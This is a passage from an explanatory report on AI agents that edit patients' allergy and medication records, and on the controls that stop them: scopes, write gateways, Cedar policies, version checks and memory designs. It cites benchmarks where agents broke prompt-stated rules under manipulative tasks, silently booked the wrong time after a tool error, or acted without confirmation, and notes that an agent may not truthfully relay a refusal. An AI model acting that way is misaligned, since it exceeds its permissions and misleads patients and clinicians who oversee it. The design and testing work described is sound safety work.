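Broader tests add examples of the same problems. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes a run in which an agent misclassified a diagnosis, carried the mistake into the final documentation, and never created the order for an urgent heart referral named in its plan. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which covers agents that talk to patients, marks an agent down if a patient agrees to 2:30 PM and the agent silently books 9:30 AM after a tool error. It gives the lowest mark to an agent that books or refills without any confirmation from the patient. The strongest agent on *HealthAgentBench* (2026), running on Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of tasks,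 but many of the tasks involve medical images or data analysis and reveal little about writing to charts.

None of this evidence measures the error in Maria's story, so we don't know how often a current agent would wrongly retire an allergy. The original MedAgentBench has no task that changes an allergy or edits an existing prescription, and Ghafouri counts only three tasks in it that require a medication order.

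### Medication and allergy errors in AI-written notes

AI scribes provide more direct evidence on allergies and medications, although they write notes for a clinician to sign and don't edit the allergy list. Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three products, which produced 565 notes. They used AI models to search every note for errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each candidate error. In 177 notes (31.3%), there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. Two clinicians checked separate samples of these remaining errors, and one upheld 20 of 21 while the other upheld all 12.

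Allergy and medication errors were the largest group, at 111 of the 618 findings. Many were duplicates, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 111 findings represent about 47 distinct errors from 33 consultations. All three products made such errors. In some consultations, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the scribe recorded a prescription and no allergy status. One scribe replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

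When one patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the allergy question, the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for suspected heart attacks, so this invented allergy could have kept the patient from an important treatment. The scribe could have written that the answer was unclear.

The products in this audit had no access to a patient's chart, which a clinic would often provide. If we exclude the invented names, sexes and dates that a chart might have prevented, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The strictness of the reviewer matters even more. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing models' instructions, the share of candidate errors that the models accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. The 31.3% figure therefore reflects one strict standard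 and doesn't transfer to other products or clinics.

Earlier studies found omissions more often than additions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Biro and colleagues, in which omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's. In a 2026 pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. Physicians also make documentation errors, and a 2025 vendor study reported invented content in 20% of their notes and 31% of AI notes for the same visits. But if an agent updates the allergy list from a faulty note, an omission in that note can leave every later prescriber without an allergy warning.

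### The Veterans Affairs case

The clearest large example of silent errors in medication and allergy data comes from an EHR replacement at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which involved no AI. In October 2020, the VA began replacing its old EHR with one that Oracle Health now supplies. By mid-2022, five sites used the new system, while 166 medical centers still used the old one. Veterans can receive care at any VA site, so the two systems had to exchange data.

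The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes a coding error that attached the wrong drug identification numbers to some prescriptions that went through the VA's mail-order pharmacy. When a doctor at a site using the new EHR prescribed a drug, the system sent the drug's number to a central database. When a doctor at a site still using the old EHR later prescribed something for the same patient, the old EHR used the numbers in that database to check for interactions, duplicates and allergies. The patients received the right drugs and the new EHR showed them correctly, so neither patients nor doctors at the new sites had any sign of a problem.

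The error went undetected for more than two years. On March 31, 2023, a doctor at an old site received an interaction warning for two drugs that don't interact, and staff traced it to the wrong number. The same fault could also have suppressed real alerts, but a missing alert would have given nobody a reason to investigate.

Oracle Health corrected the code within a week, on April 7, but the correction applied only to new prescriptions. The wrong numbers already in the database stayed there. In December 2023, active prescription data for about 120,000 patients were still incorrect. About 67,000 of these patients had received care and prescriptions at old sites. A VA pharmacy council had withdrawn its request for corrected data the month before because the remaining prescriptions would expire by April 2024.

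The investigation also found other transmission faults that left some medication and allergy entries missing, duplicated or wrong in the central database. Discontinued drugs could appear as active, and allergy warnings could fail to appear or appear for the wrong drug. The VA couldn't tell which patients were affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or a recorded allergy at a new site as at risk. That group was roughly 250,000 people, of whom about 190,000 had a prescription, 126,000 had an allergy and 68,000 had both. The number of injuries is unknown.

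The inspector general did describe one patient whose care suffered. A brain injury had left the patient short of cortisol, a hormone, and the patient needed prednisone every day for life. In spring 2023, the patient entered a residential program at an old site. The data that the pharmacist there could see didn't include the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. The drug looked like a course that had ended months earlier, so the program's staff didn't order it. On the fifth day, the patient became withdrawn, then angry and faint, then found the prescription on a personal phone and showed it to a nurse. The patient was treated in an emergency room and returned the same evening.

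Before the launch, testers had checked that data from the new EHR reached the database, but not what a doctor at an old site would see. Once the faults were known, the VA told doctors at the old sites to check for interactions and allergies by hand, but it had no process to confirm that they had received the message or done the checks.

Nurses at the VA's site in Columbus, Ohio, also made silent changes without realizing it. While reviewing medication lists, they clicked a button labeled "complete", thinking it marked the review as finished. The button made the patient's medication order inactive, and the software didn't notify the prescriber. The nurses cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients this way before anyone noticed. They were qualified and had legitimate access, so the harm came from the missing notice rather than from who made the change. An agent could misunderstand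 the same label and cancel orders much faster.

On February 6, 2025, almost two years after the discovery, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on correcting the central database. It closed the last of its nine recommendations in August 2025.

The case doesn't show how often an AI agent would make such errors. An agent's errors could be harder to trace than those from a coding fault, which repeat in a regular pattern. The agent's errors vary from one patient to the next, so correcting one wouldn't lead staff to the others.

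### How long a wrong value stays in force

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls the delay between an action and its discovery "the relevant safety variable". Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that a health system's agent makes 100,000 updates to medications and allergies a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. It would then make 500 errors a year.

If the errors arrive evenly through the year, the number in force at any moment is the yearly number multiplied by the fraction of a year that each one lasts:

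errors in force = errors per year × days each error lasts ÷ 365

If each error lasts 180 days, about 247 wrong entries are in patients' records on a typical day (500 × 180 ÷ 365). If each lasts 7 days, there are about 10, even though the agent is equally accurate. To achieve the same reduction, a factor of almost 26, through accuracy alone, the agent would have to cut its error rate from one in 200 updates to about one in 5,100.

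Some errors last longer than others, so the calculation uses their average duration instead of 180 or 7 days. A few errors that go unnoticed for years can make up most of that average. Suppose staff find 95% of the errors within a week, and the other 5% last five years, as a missing allergy easily could. The average is then about 98 days, and the records contain about 134 wrong entries once the system has run for five years. About 125 of those are the long-lasting errors, although the agent makes only 25 of them a year.

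Telling a responsible person about each change should shorten these delays. Asking before the change takes effect could also keep some errors out of the record, if the reviewer catches them. For an allergy, notice after the change is weaker protection, because even an error that lasts a week can injure Maria if she needs an antibiotic that week.

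## How does software stop an agent from changing a protected record?

Software can keep a wrong value out of a record only by checking each edit before it takes effect. Computer scientists worked out the basic rules for these checks in the 1970s and 1980s, first for military computers and then for business ones. The rules apply well to health records, and several current agent designs reuse parts of them.

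### Two older models of data integrity

K. J. Biba set out the earlier model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Work on computer security had mainly concerned who could see secret information, and Biba asked who should be able to change information. He gave each data item an integrity level according to the damage that tampering could cause, and each program a level according to how far people could trust it. A program may change only items at its own level or below:

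a program may change an item only if level(item) ≤ level(program)

Suppose Maria's allergy record and her doctor have level 3, and her reminder and the agent have level 1. The agent may change the reminder, because 1 ≤ 1, but not the allergy record, because 3 is greater than 1. The doctor may change both.

Biba described three versions of the rule, which treat reading differently. His "ring" policy lets a program read anything, which makes it the closest to an agent that can read an allergy but not change it, but each program has to check for itself whether the data it reads are sound. The "strict" policy, now the best known, also stops a program from reading items below its own level, so that bad data cannot influence trusted software. That would not work in a clinic, because Maria's doctor could not read her messages or a level 1 agent's proposal. Under the ring policy, the doctor can read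 the proposal and, as its reviewer, has to check it.

Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted item it has read. If Maria's agent opened a stranger's email, which is at level 0, it could no longer move her reminder, even if a hidden instruction in the email told it to. Biba found the policy awkward in practice because a program can lock itself out of its own work and have to restart. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the same principle to language models and reduces this problem by letting a subagent read the untrusted text, so the main agent keeps its privileges.

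Biba's rule determines who may change an item, but not what a proper change looks like. Maria's doctor could delete the allergy without leaving a trace and still comply with it. In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson published a model based on how businesses protect their books. A bank clerk does not type a new balance into a customer's account. She runs a procedure that takes money from one account, adds it to another and logs the transfer. The parts of the Clark-Wilson model correspond closely to parts of a health record system:

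| Part of the model | Meaning | Example from Maria's care |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item | Data that only certified procedures may change | Her penicillin allergy and warfarin order |
| Unconstrained data item | Input that nobody has vouched for | Her chat message, or the agent's draft |
| Transformation procedure | A certified program that moves protected data from one valid state to another | The EHR function that applies an accepted allergy change |
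| Integrity verification procedure | A check that the protected data are in a valid state | A nightly search for active orders without a dose or prescriber |
| Access triple | A statement of who may run which procedure on which data | Her doctor may run "retire allergy" on her allergy list |
| Separation of duty | A division of the work so that no one controls all of it | The agent proposes a change and a reviewer accepts it |
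| Log | A list of changes that people can add to but not edit | The old value, new value, reviewer and time |

The model applies to clinicians as well as agents, and it depends on someone certifying each procedure properly. Under Clark and Wilson's model, the "complete" button that misled the nurses in Columbus should not have passed certification, because it stopped an order without telling the prescriber. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) draws on both models in a design for agents' own notes, and requires at least two independent sources before a note can gain authority.

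Biba's report describes a reference monitor, the software that applies an integrity rule. The monitor must check every access, resist tampering, and be proven to follow the rule. Few hospitals could supply that proof, but they can still ask whether an agent can bypass or alter the monitor.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the agent's prompt, such as "Never change a patient's allergies." The model usually follows it. But the model processes that sentence along with Maria's messages and her chart, and any of this text can lead it to produce a forbidden tool call anyway. If that happens, the sentence doesn't stop the outside software from running the call.

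In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three benchmarks, including MedAgentBench. When the prompt was the only safeguard, agents in 20% to 78% of tasks broke rules that software could have enforced. One airline agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, although its prompt forbade this. Stronger models did better: on the airline agent's benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, and newer models may well improve on that. However, a hospital needs to know whether an agent can change a recorded allergy at all, which a low violation rate does not show.

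*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reproduces the figures for MedAgentBench. With general-purpose tools, the agent broke at least one of 23 rules in 39% of ordinary tasks and in 78% of tasks written to manipulate it. Once software enforced those rules, the rate necessarily fell to zero, because the software refuses any call that breaks one. Not every violation would hurt a patient, since some rules concern details such as which code list identifies a drug.

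Hong and colleagues found that software could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements they analyzed, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. Agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, possibly because an agent can try a permitted action after a refusal.

### Separate tools for reading and writing

If an agent's only allergy tool is a read function, none of its tool calls can change an allergy. Benchmarks already separate tools that read from tools that write. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agent nine tools that read health records and three that write to them. In *PhysicianBench*, the writing tools create medication orders, test orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A clinic could protect medications by removing the tool for medication orders while keeping the one for appointments.

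The separation fails if the agent also has a general tool that can send any request to the server, as in the original MedAgentBench. Hong and colleagues replaced the general tools with a specific tool for each function. The share of runs with a violation fell from 39% to 23% on ordinary tasks and from 78% to 62% on manipulative ones, but the agent could still misuse the tools it had.

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, a GPT-4o agent that manages appointments with only eight tools, none of which can edit an allergy or a medication. Four tools find, book, move and cancel appointments. The others list a patient's appointments, list providers, send confirmations and look up facility information. Each free slot has an identifier tied to one provider, so the agent cannot book Dr. A's slot under Dr. B's name.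 To move or cancel a visit, the agent needs an appointment identifier from the patient's own list, and a cancellation also requires confirmation.

Hasan and colleagues tested CareConnect on 680 synthetic scenarios, and it completed 624 (91.8%), including 115 of the 130 that involved moving or cancelling appointments. Of its 3,462 tool calls, 179 were wrong. They report that checks caught every error before it reached the database, but they probably mean malformed or inconsistent calls. Eleven of the 56 failed scenarios involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday, and a valid slot on the wrong Friday would pass a format check. The test shows that a scheduling agent can be useful without medication tools, but not how often it would book the wrong visit in practice, because CareConnect has not yet handled real patients or connected to a hospital's EHR.

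### Access scopes

Tools are part of the agent's software, and a developer could add a dangerous one by mistake. The EHR can apply a separate limit. An outside program requesting EHR data normally presents an access token, a digital pass that the EHR's login system issues. Under SMART on FHIR, the usual standard for these tokens in health care, each token has scopes, each of which specifies a record type and what the program may do with it.

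In the standard's second version, the letters after the record type stand for create (c), read (r), update (u), delete (d) and search (s). Maria's agent could have a token with these scopes:

| Scope | What it allows for Maria's records |
|---|---|
| `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Read and search her allergies |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | Read and search her medication orders |
| `patient/Appointment.rus` | Read, update and search her appointments |

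If the agent tried to set a patient's penicillin allergy to "inactive", a correctly configured EHR server would reject the change, because the agent's access token lacks the "u" (update) permission for AllergyIntolerance. The rejection does not depend on the prompt, the model or the agent's tools. Some servers still use the first version of the SMART on FHIR standard, which offers only "read" and "write" permissions, so a clinic using one could not let an agent update appointments without also letting it create and delete them.

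Scopes are too coarse for some of the decisions in Maria's case. FHIR treats a cancellation as an update to the appointment's status, so the update permission that lets the agent move her blood test also lets it cancel the specialist visit she waited six months for. A scope for a whole record type also cannot allow the agent to change a reminder's time while blocking changes to its frequency. When a server refuses an edit, the request fails and no reviewer learns that Maria said something new about her allergy.

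### A gateway for every attempted change

A write gateway can make these finer decisions. This software receives each attempted change and allows, refuses or redirects it. The agent has no login or token of its own for writing to the data, so it has to go through the gateway.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for coordinating care, for example when a hospital discharges a patient to a nursing facility. A language model drafts an action, and separate software with fixed rules checks five things in order: the agent's permissions, whether each claim points to a source, whether the action meets local policy and its prerequisites, whether the request is complete and consistent, and how risky the action is and who is responsible for it. The software then approves the action, sends it back for revision, vetoes it or passes it to a person. High-risk orders remain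 drafts until an authorized clinician signs them.

The checks use a time-stamped snapshot of the data from before the agent made its proposal, so investigators can later see which data the system had then. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old entry, it will no longer match its fingerprint. Hospitals can adjust numerical limits within set ranges, but they cannot let an action skip the checks or be approved while uncertainty remains unresolved.

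Wu and colleagues have tried ClinGuard only on past hospital data and claim no safety benefit yet. They acknowledge that someone with enough privileges could cut off or replace the log.

A stricter gateway carries out none of the changes an agent proposes. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype that connects agents to a simulated patient monitor and ventilator. The agents can read measurements and alarms but can only make "dry-run" proposals to change a setting. In one example, an agent asks to set the ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45%. The gateway checks that the value is between 21% and 100%, that the agent has named the right device and that the data are recent. It then accepts the proposal without sending anything to the ventilator. The prototype has no connection for carrying out changes, so even a person's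 approval does not trigger one.

Gerlach and Fischer read twelve kinds of data and made seven tool calls through the gateway while counting commands sent to the devices. The count stayed at zero, and the devices' settings did not change. In a separate test of seven proposals, the gateway accepted three as dry runs and rejected four that were invalid or did not fit the situation. These were small tests on simulated devices, under the assumption that nobody had compromised the computer or bypassed the gateway. The approval tests also did not verify the approver's identity, which a clinic would have to do.

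In the same project, the gateway kept the agent from controlling the ventilator, but the agent could still give someone the wrong information about it. Five language models answered 28 questions about the devices three times each, and 414 of the 420 answers passed. In three of the six failures, a model correctly wrote that no alarm was active but set the alarm field in its answer to "true". A program that used only that field would have reported a false alarm.

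### Rules written as code

A gateway needs rules that it can apply in the same way every time. Developers can write these as "policy as code", short statements that a program evaluates for each request. Amazon's open-source language Cedar is designed for this. A simplified Cedar rule that protects all allergy records from agents could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal is Agent,
  action in [Action::"create", Action::"update", Action::"delete"],
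  resource is AllergyIntolerance
);
```

A "forbid" rule in Cedar overrides any rule that permits the same request, so a permission granted elsewhere by mistake cannot let the agent edit the allergy record. A clinic's security staff can read and check the rule.

Mondl and colleagues tested whether AI could translate a written policy into such rules. They used an 88-rule policy for agents that use an EHR, which Hong and colleagues had produced with help from GPT-5.2. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the Cedar version, a conventional program checked it for syntax errors and contradictions, and another model compared its meaning with the original text. A third model added technical constraints from Hong and colleagues' software.

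They then replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs to see which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked:

| Recorded runs | Runs blocked | Runs that attempted a write | Writing runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, general tools | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, specific tools | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary tasks, specific tools and hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Manipulative tasks, general tools | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
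| Manipulative tasks, specific tools | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
| Manipulative tasks, specific tools and hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

The rules stopped every run that attempted a write in the manipulative tasks, but they also stopped nearly every such run in the ordinary tasks, where the user wanted many of the writes. A single rule forbidding all writes would have scored slightly better. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before it writes, and the recorded runs evidently seldom included that exchange. With specific tools, 94 of the 173 blocked runs in ordinary tasks never attempted a write, so the rules also interfered with reading. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered, not how many tasks an agent could finish under them. They warn that developers may switch off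 protections that are too restrictive.

A rule may check less than its title suggests. One rule that is meant to require an allergy check before a medication order only searches the user's earlier messages for words such as "allergy", "reviewed" or "none". If Maria's doctor wrote "allergies reviewed" and then asked for amoxicillin, the order would satisfy the rule even if she were allergic to it, because the rule never compares the drug with her allergy list. A better rule would have the gateway read that list.

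The Cedar set also permits any request that no rule forbids. That is reasonable for a benchmark with a fixed list of tools, but if a clinic later added a tool for editing allergies, the agent could use it until someone wrote a rule against it. Cedar's own default, which is to deny any request that no rule permits, is safer for health records.

### Version checks for outdated copies

An edit can follow every rule and still restore an old value, as when Maria's agent saved an outdated medication list over her doctor's change to the warfarin dose.

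FHIR servers can use version numbers to stop an agent from overwriting an edit it hasn't read. Suppose Maria's order was at version 7 when the agent read it, and the doctor's edit made it version 8. The agent's write includes the condition "only if this is still version 7" in a field called If-Match. Because the versions differ, the server returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. The agent then has to read the order again. The gateway should add the condition to every write, because an agent might leave it out.

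An agent under this design would not edit the warfarin order, but it could overwrite an appointment that the clinic had just moved. A proposal can also be based on outdated data. Gerlach and Fischer's gateway rejected one that used version 1 of a device's data after version 2 had arrived, and another that used a measurement more than five seconds old.

A version check only compares the agent's copy with the record, so it cannot detect when the record itself no longer matches the patient's actual treatment.

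### Three attempted changes to Maria's data

Suppose Maria's clinic gives her agent a gateway with these protections. The clinic classifies reminder times and a short free-text summary, which it sends with referrals, as operational state. One afternoon, the agent attempts three changes:

| Attempted change | What the gateway finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the warfarin reminder from 8:00 to 9:00 | An editable item, only the time differs, and 9:00 is within the permitted window | Saved and logged |
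| Set the penicillin allergy to "inactive" | A protected record | Refused and turned into a proposal |
| Replace the referral summary with a shorter text | An editable item with valid text | Saved and logged, although the new text omits the allergy |

For the reminder, the gateway compares the old and new versions field by field. The drug, amount and frequency are unchanged, the version number is current, and the clinic allows any time from 7:00 to 10:00, so the gateway saves the change and notifies Maria. If the agent had also changed "once daily" to "twice daily", the gateway would have refused the whole edit.

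The agent tries to change the allergy record because Maria wrote that she hadn't had any trouble with penicillin for years. The gateway leaves the record unchanged and creates a proposal with the current value, the requested value and Maria's exact words. A reviewer can accept or reject the proposal. The gateway also returns a message to the agent, such as "Not changed. Sent for review." The agent should pass this on to Maria, but the gateway cannot guarantee that the agent will do so truthfully.

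Rules based on record types do not protect allergy information that is repeated in the summary. The old text was "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily. Severe penicillin allergy (anaphylaxis). Next clotting test on Tuesday." To save space, the agent shortens it to "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily. Next clotting test on Tuesday." The AllergyIntolerance record still lists the allergy as active, so the agent has broken no rule. But the clinic faxes the summary to a specialist who has no access to its EHR. He sees no allergy and may prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

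*EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarizes charts, lists leaving out clinically relevant facts among its main risks. Its remedies include tying each statement to the source data, reporting missing data explicitly and testing the software on difficult cases before use. These measures make omissions less likely, but they still depend partly on a model writing a good summary.

A more reliable fix is to keep the protected facts out of the text the agent writes. Ordinary software would copy Maria's active allergies and medications from her chart into a fixed block at the top of the summary each time the clinic sends it. The agent could edit only the text below the block. If the gateway could not read the allergy list, it would hold the summary back or print "allergies not available" instead of leaving the block blank.

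The agent could still write "penicillin allergy probably outgrown" under the block. Searching for the word "penicillin" would find the sentence but not show whether it contradicts the record. The gateway could send any text that mentions an allergy, a drug or a dose to a reviewer. This would catch most such sentences but cause some unnecessary reviews, and it could miss indirect wording such as "no longer needs to avoid the antibiotic". A second language model might catch that wording, but it would make mistakes too. For a similar reason, Mondl and colleagues' Cedar set omits rules that require judging free text. Because these checks can miss contradictions, the fixed block has to be prominent enough that a reader would notice a conflict.

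### Agents that work through the screen

The gateway protects Maria's allergy record only if the agent has no other way to change it. An agent that operates a screen, such as OpenAI's computer-use agents for health care, can change the record through the screen instead. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, describes how such agents work from screenshots.

Scopes are attached to the token that a program presents at the EHR's data interface. An agent that works through the screen doesn't use that token. It uses the EHR's normal application under someone's account and can do whatever that account is allowed to do. If the agent uses the login of Maria's doctor, it can open her allergy list, select "inactive" and click "save". The read-only scope for AllergyIntolerance doesn't block this change because the change doesn't go through the data interface. The EHR may also record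 the doctor as the person who made the edit, which would make the provenance wrong.

Rules for tool calls are hard to apply to clicks. A call to update an allergy includes the record type and the new value, and the gateway can check both. A click gives only a screen position, which could be the "save" button for an appointment on one page and for an allergy on the next. Software could try to identify the page from a screenshot, but it might get the page wrong. Hong and colleagues make a related distinction between general-purpose agents, which can control a keyboard and mouse, and agents with a fixed set of tools for a specific job. The few benchmarks they found with precise, checkable rules were all for agents with fixed tools, because developers can list what those agents can do.

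The most dependable way to limit an agent that operates software through the screen is to restrict its account. A hospital can give the agent its own account, which can view allergies and medications but cannot edit them, sign orders or change its own permissions. If the agent tries to edit a patient's allergy list, the "save" button is missing or the electronic health record system rejects the edit. A separate account also puts the agent's name in the log, so staff can find all its changes if they discover an error.

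Hospitals usually design EHR accounts around people's jobs, so copying one for an agent may give it too much access. A clinic nurse's account, for example, might allow her to update allergies as well as book appointments, and a scheduling agent needs only the booking permission. The hospital may have to create a new type of account and test it by trying to change a protected record on every page the agent can reach. It would also have to prevent the agent from switching to a clinician's open session on the same computer. If the EHR cannot separate permission to edit appointments from permission to edit allergies, the agent should have a view-only account on the screen and change appointments through the gateway.

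## Where do agents with their own memory keep allergies and medications?

A write gateway protects Maria's chart, but a personal agent also keeps its own notes outside the chart. If the agent drops her penicillin allergy from those notes, it may tell her that amoxicillin is safe even though the clinic's record still lists the allergy. Published designs for such notes handle allergies very differently.

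Suppose Maria tells her agent in March, "I'm severely allergic to penicillin." In June she says, "I haven't had any trouble with penicillin for years", meaning that she hasn't taken it. The designs differ in where the agent stores the first remark, whether the second can replace it, and whether anyone confirms either one.

### When the newest statement wins

General-purpose memory systems often resolve contradictions in favor of the latest statement. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems such as Mem0 and Zep as editing older facts to match what the user said last. That description is probably too broad, since the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists Zep among the systems that keep earlier values as versions. Where a system does favor the latest statement, this works well for a new street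 address but badly for an allergy.

The same survey separates three situations that a newest-wins rule would treat alike. A new value can replace an old one, as when the clinic lowers Maria's warfarin from 5 mg to 4 mg. A user can correct something that was wrong from the start, for example if the agent had recorded her sister's allergy as Maria's. Two values can both be right in different circumstances, such as 5 mg on weekdays and 4 mg at weekends.

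Maria's June remark fits none of these, because it doesn't contradict her allergy. A rule for resolving conflicts can't help if the model has already misclassified the remark as a conflict.

### HealthJev's five layers

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, describe HealthJev, an open-source health agent that divides its memory into five layers:

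| Layer | What it holds | Can a user's conversations change it? |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Rules of behavior, safety limits and conditions for escalating a problem | No |
| L1 | Shared health knowledge and directions for using tools | No |
| L2 | The user's profile, including chronic conditions, allergies, medications, preferences and goals | Yes |
| L3 | Reusable procedures, such as how to plan meals or follow up on a medication | Yes, and a trained gate screens new lessons |
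| L4 | Traces of single conversations, such as a passing symptom | Yes |

HealthJev's protected area holds the agent's rules and general knowledge. Maria's allergy would instead be in L2, next to her taste in food. After each conversation, the agent sorts new information by its expected future use and can update the profile with stable facts about the user. It would create an allergy entry from her March remark, and could remove that entry if the model misread her June remark. Li and colleagues do not describe anyone who would confirm either change.

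The gate, a small model called JevGate, would not catch the error either, because it accepts or rejects lessons the agent has drawn from finished cases and doesn't screen facts in the profile. On 600 test cases, half of which deserved admission, its decisions matched the reference labels 73.5% of the time, up from 53.2% before training, which was barely better than guessing. In regular use across six biomedical tasks, it admitted 81.8% of the lessons.

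Extending this gate to the profile would not make the allergy record safe, because the gate still disagreed with the labels in about one case in four. Its input also included the correct answer to each case, which an agent talking to Maria would not have.

To test the whole agent, Li and colleagues built 20 simulated users from real hospital records and ran 90 days of conversations with each. The agent started without a profile of the users and had only the information they gave it. Some tasks checked whether it used the newest value, such as asking on day 45 about a dose that had changed on day 12. A language model, GLM-5.2, scored each day from 0 to 1. HealthJev averaged 0.668, compared with 0.634 for the next-best system, MemoryBank, and 0.510 for an agent with no memory. HealthJev scored higher than MemoryBank for 15 of the 20 users.

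The layers therefore seem to help an agent support someone over several months, but the result is little evidence of how well they handle allergies. Each daily score combines recall, privacy, numerical accuracy and several other qualities, and questions about medication made up only 1.8% of the users' goals. Li and colleagues give no separate result for the test's 294 checks on matters such as keeping key medical facts and correcting misreported values. No human rated the conversations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can't fully reproduce the ambiguity of real ones, and Maria's June remark is dangerous because it is ambiguous.

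### PIA's typed records and quotations

A stored conclusion about an allergy can mislead an agent if nothing shows where it came from. *StackPlanner* (2026), a design for teams of cooperating agents, gives the example of a parent asking whether a child with a possible penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin. The memory contains the note "allergy ruled out", without details. The agent combines this with the general knowledge that people often misreport penicillin allergies, and confidently answers yes. *StackPlanner* recommends storing a source, date and confidence level with every critical entry, and asking for clarification when the evidence is incomplete.

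PIA runs behind a consumer health agent and turns conversations into typed records, which hold much of the user's allergy and medication information. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the internet company Naver presented the system in September 2026. The paper, *PIA* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), lists 23 record types, including one for allergies, which the agent consults before it suggests any drug or diet. A single dose and an ongoing prescription have separate types, so if Maria says she skipped last night's warfarin, the agent should not record that she has stopped taking it.

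Each record includes an exact quotation from the user, the time of the event if she gave one, and the time she mentioned it. Values she didn't state stay empty. The memory layer is not allowed to diagnose, prescribe or decide what caused a symptom.

Under these rules, Maria's March remark would produce an allergy record with her own words attached. Her June remark should not change that record, because she never said that the allergy had ended. If the model marked the allergy as resolved anyway, anyone who compared the record with the quotation could see the mistake, but PIA has no reviewer assigned to do this.

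Most of these rules are instructions to a language model, but PIA has one strict software check. It stores a test result only if the test's name exactly matches an entry in a dictionary of 319 tests and 4,494 alternative names, and it queues near matches for later review. The check covers only test results. The developers are still working on extending it to medications and don't mention allergies.

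PIA's developers also removed a check from the part of the system that summarizes each user. In an earlier version, the summary followed a fixed structure, and software rejected any claim it couldn't trace to a record. The developers dropped this approach because the wording of their questions to the model affected summary quality more. The summary's limits on giving advice now depend on those questions and on safeguards in the health agent.

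PIA's list of record types describes allergies as "confirmed", but Yoon and colleagues don't explain who confirms them. Users can correct or delete their records at any time. This gives Maria control over notes about herself, but she could also remove the allergy by mistake without a clinician hearing of it.

In tests with 20 invented users, PIA never kept a remark it should have ignored, but it missed about one in nine of the remarks worth keeping. A model acting as judge passed 88.3% of the storage tests. Yoon and colleagues don't report allergies separately. If the agent missed Maria's remark in March, it would have no record of her allergy to consult.

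### An append-only memory with coded checks

An agent with append-only memory can add facts but can't change or delete old ones. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) combines such a memory with ordinary program code. After each conversation, a model adds dated facts to a list. Periodically, a model reads the list and writes code that describes the user's current state, with fields for allergies and medications. Short programs then check that state for problems.

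One of the examples is very close to Maria's case. In March 2024, a user mentions a severe penicillin allergy. Ten months later, she tells the agent that a doctor has prescribed amoxicillin for a sinus infection. The coded state gives both entries the drug class "penicillin", and a 12-line program compares them:

for every current medication and every allergy, raise an alert if medication.drug_class = allergy.drug_class

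The classes match, so a critical alert appears at the start of her next conversation, although she never asked about it. The comparison does not use a model.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Li tested five versions on 300 questions about long conversations and on 40 situations that called for an unprompted alert:

| Version of the memory | Questions answered correctly | Alerts raised |
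|---|---|---|
| Code with a basic search of old conversations | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Append-only list of facts | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| One code file, rewritten after each conversation | 65.7% | 40.0% |
| Append-only list, with code rebuilt from the whole list | 78.0% | 67.5% |
| The same, with coded checks | 78.0% | 100% |

The append-only list improved recall by 19 percentage points over the basic version. Rewriting a single file after each conversation scored 10 points below the list because each rewrite dropped earlier facts. A health agent that keeps rewriting a single patient summary could lose an allergy the same way, even if no one had mentioned the allergy.

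The coded checks did not affect recall, but they increased the share of alerts issued from 67.5% to 100%. These alerts concerned passports, finances, schedules and deadlines as well as drug conflicts. Mem0, which has no such checks, issued 90% of the same alerts. On 20 harder situations, the full design issued 85% and Mem0 80%, a difference too small to mean much with so few cases.

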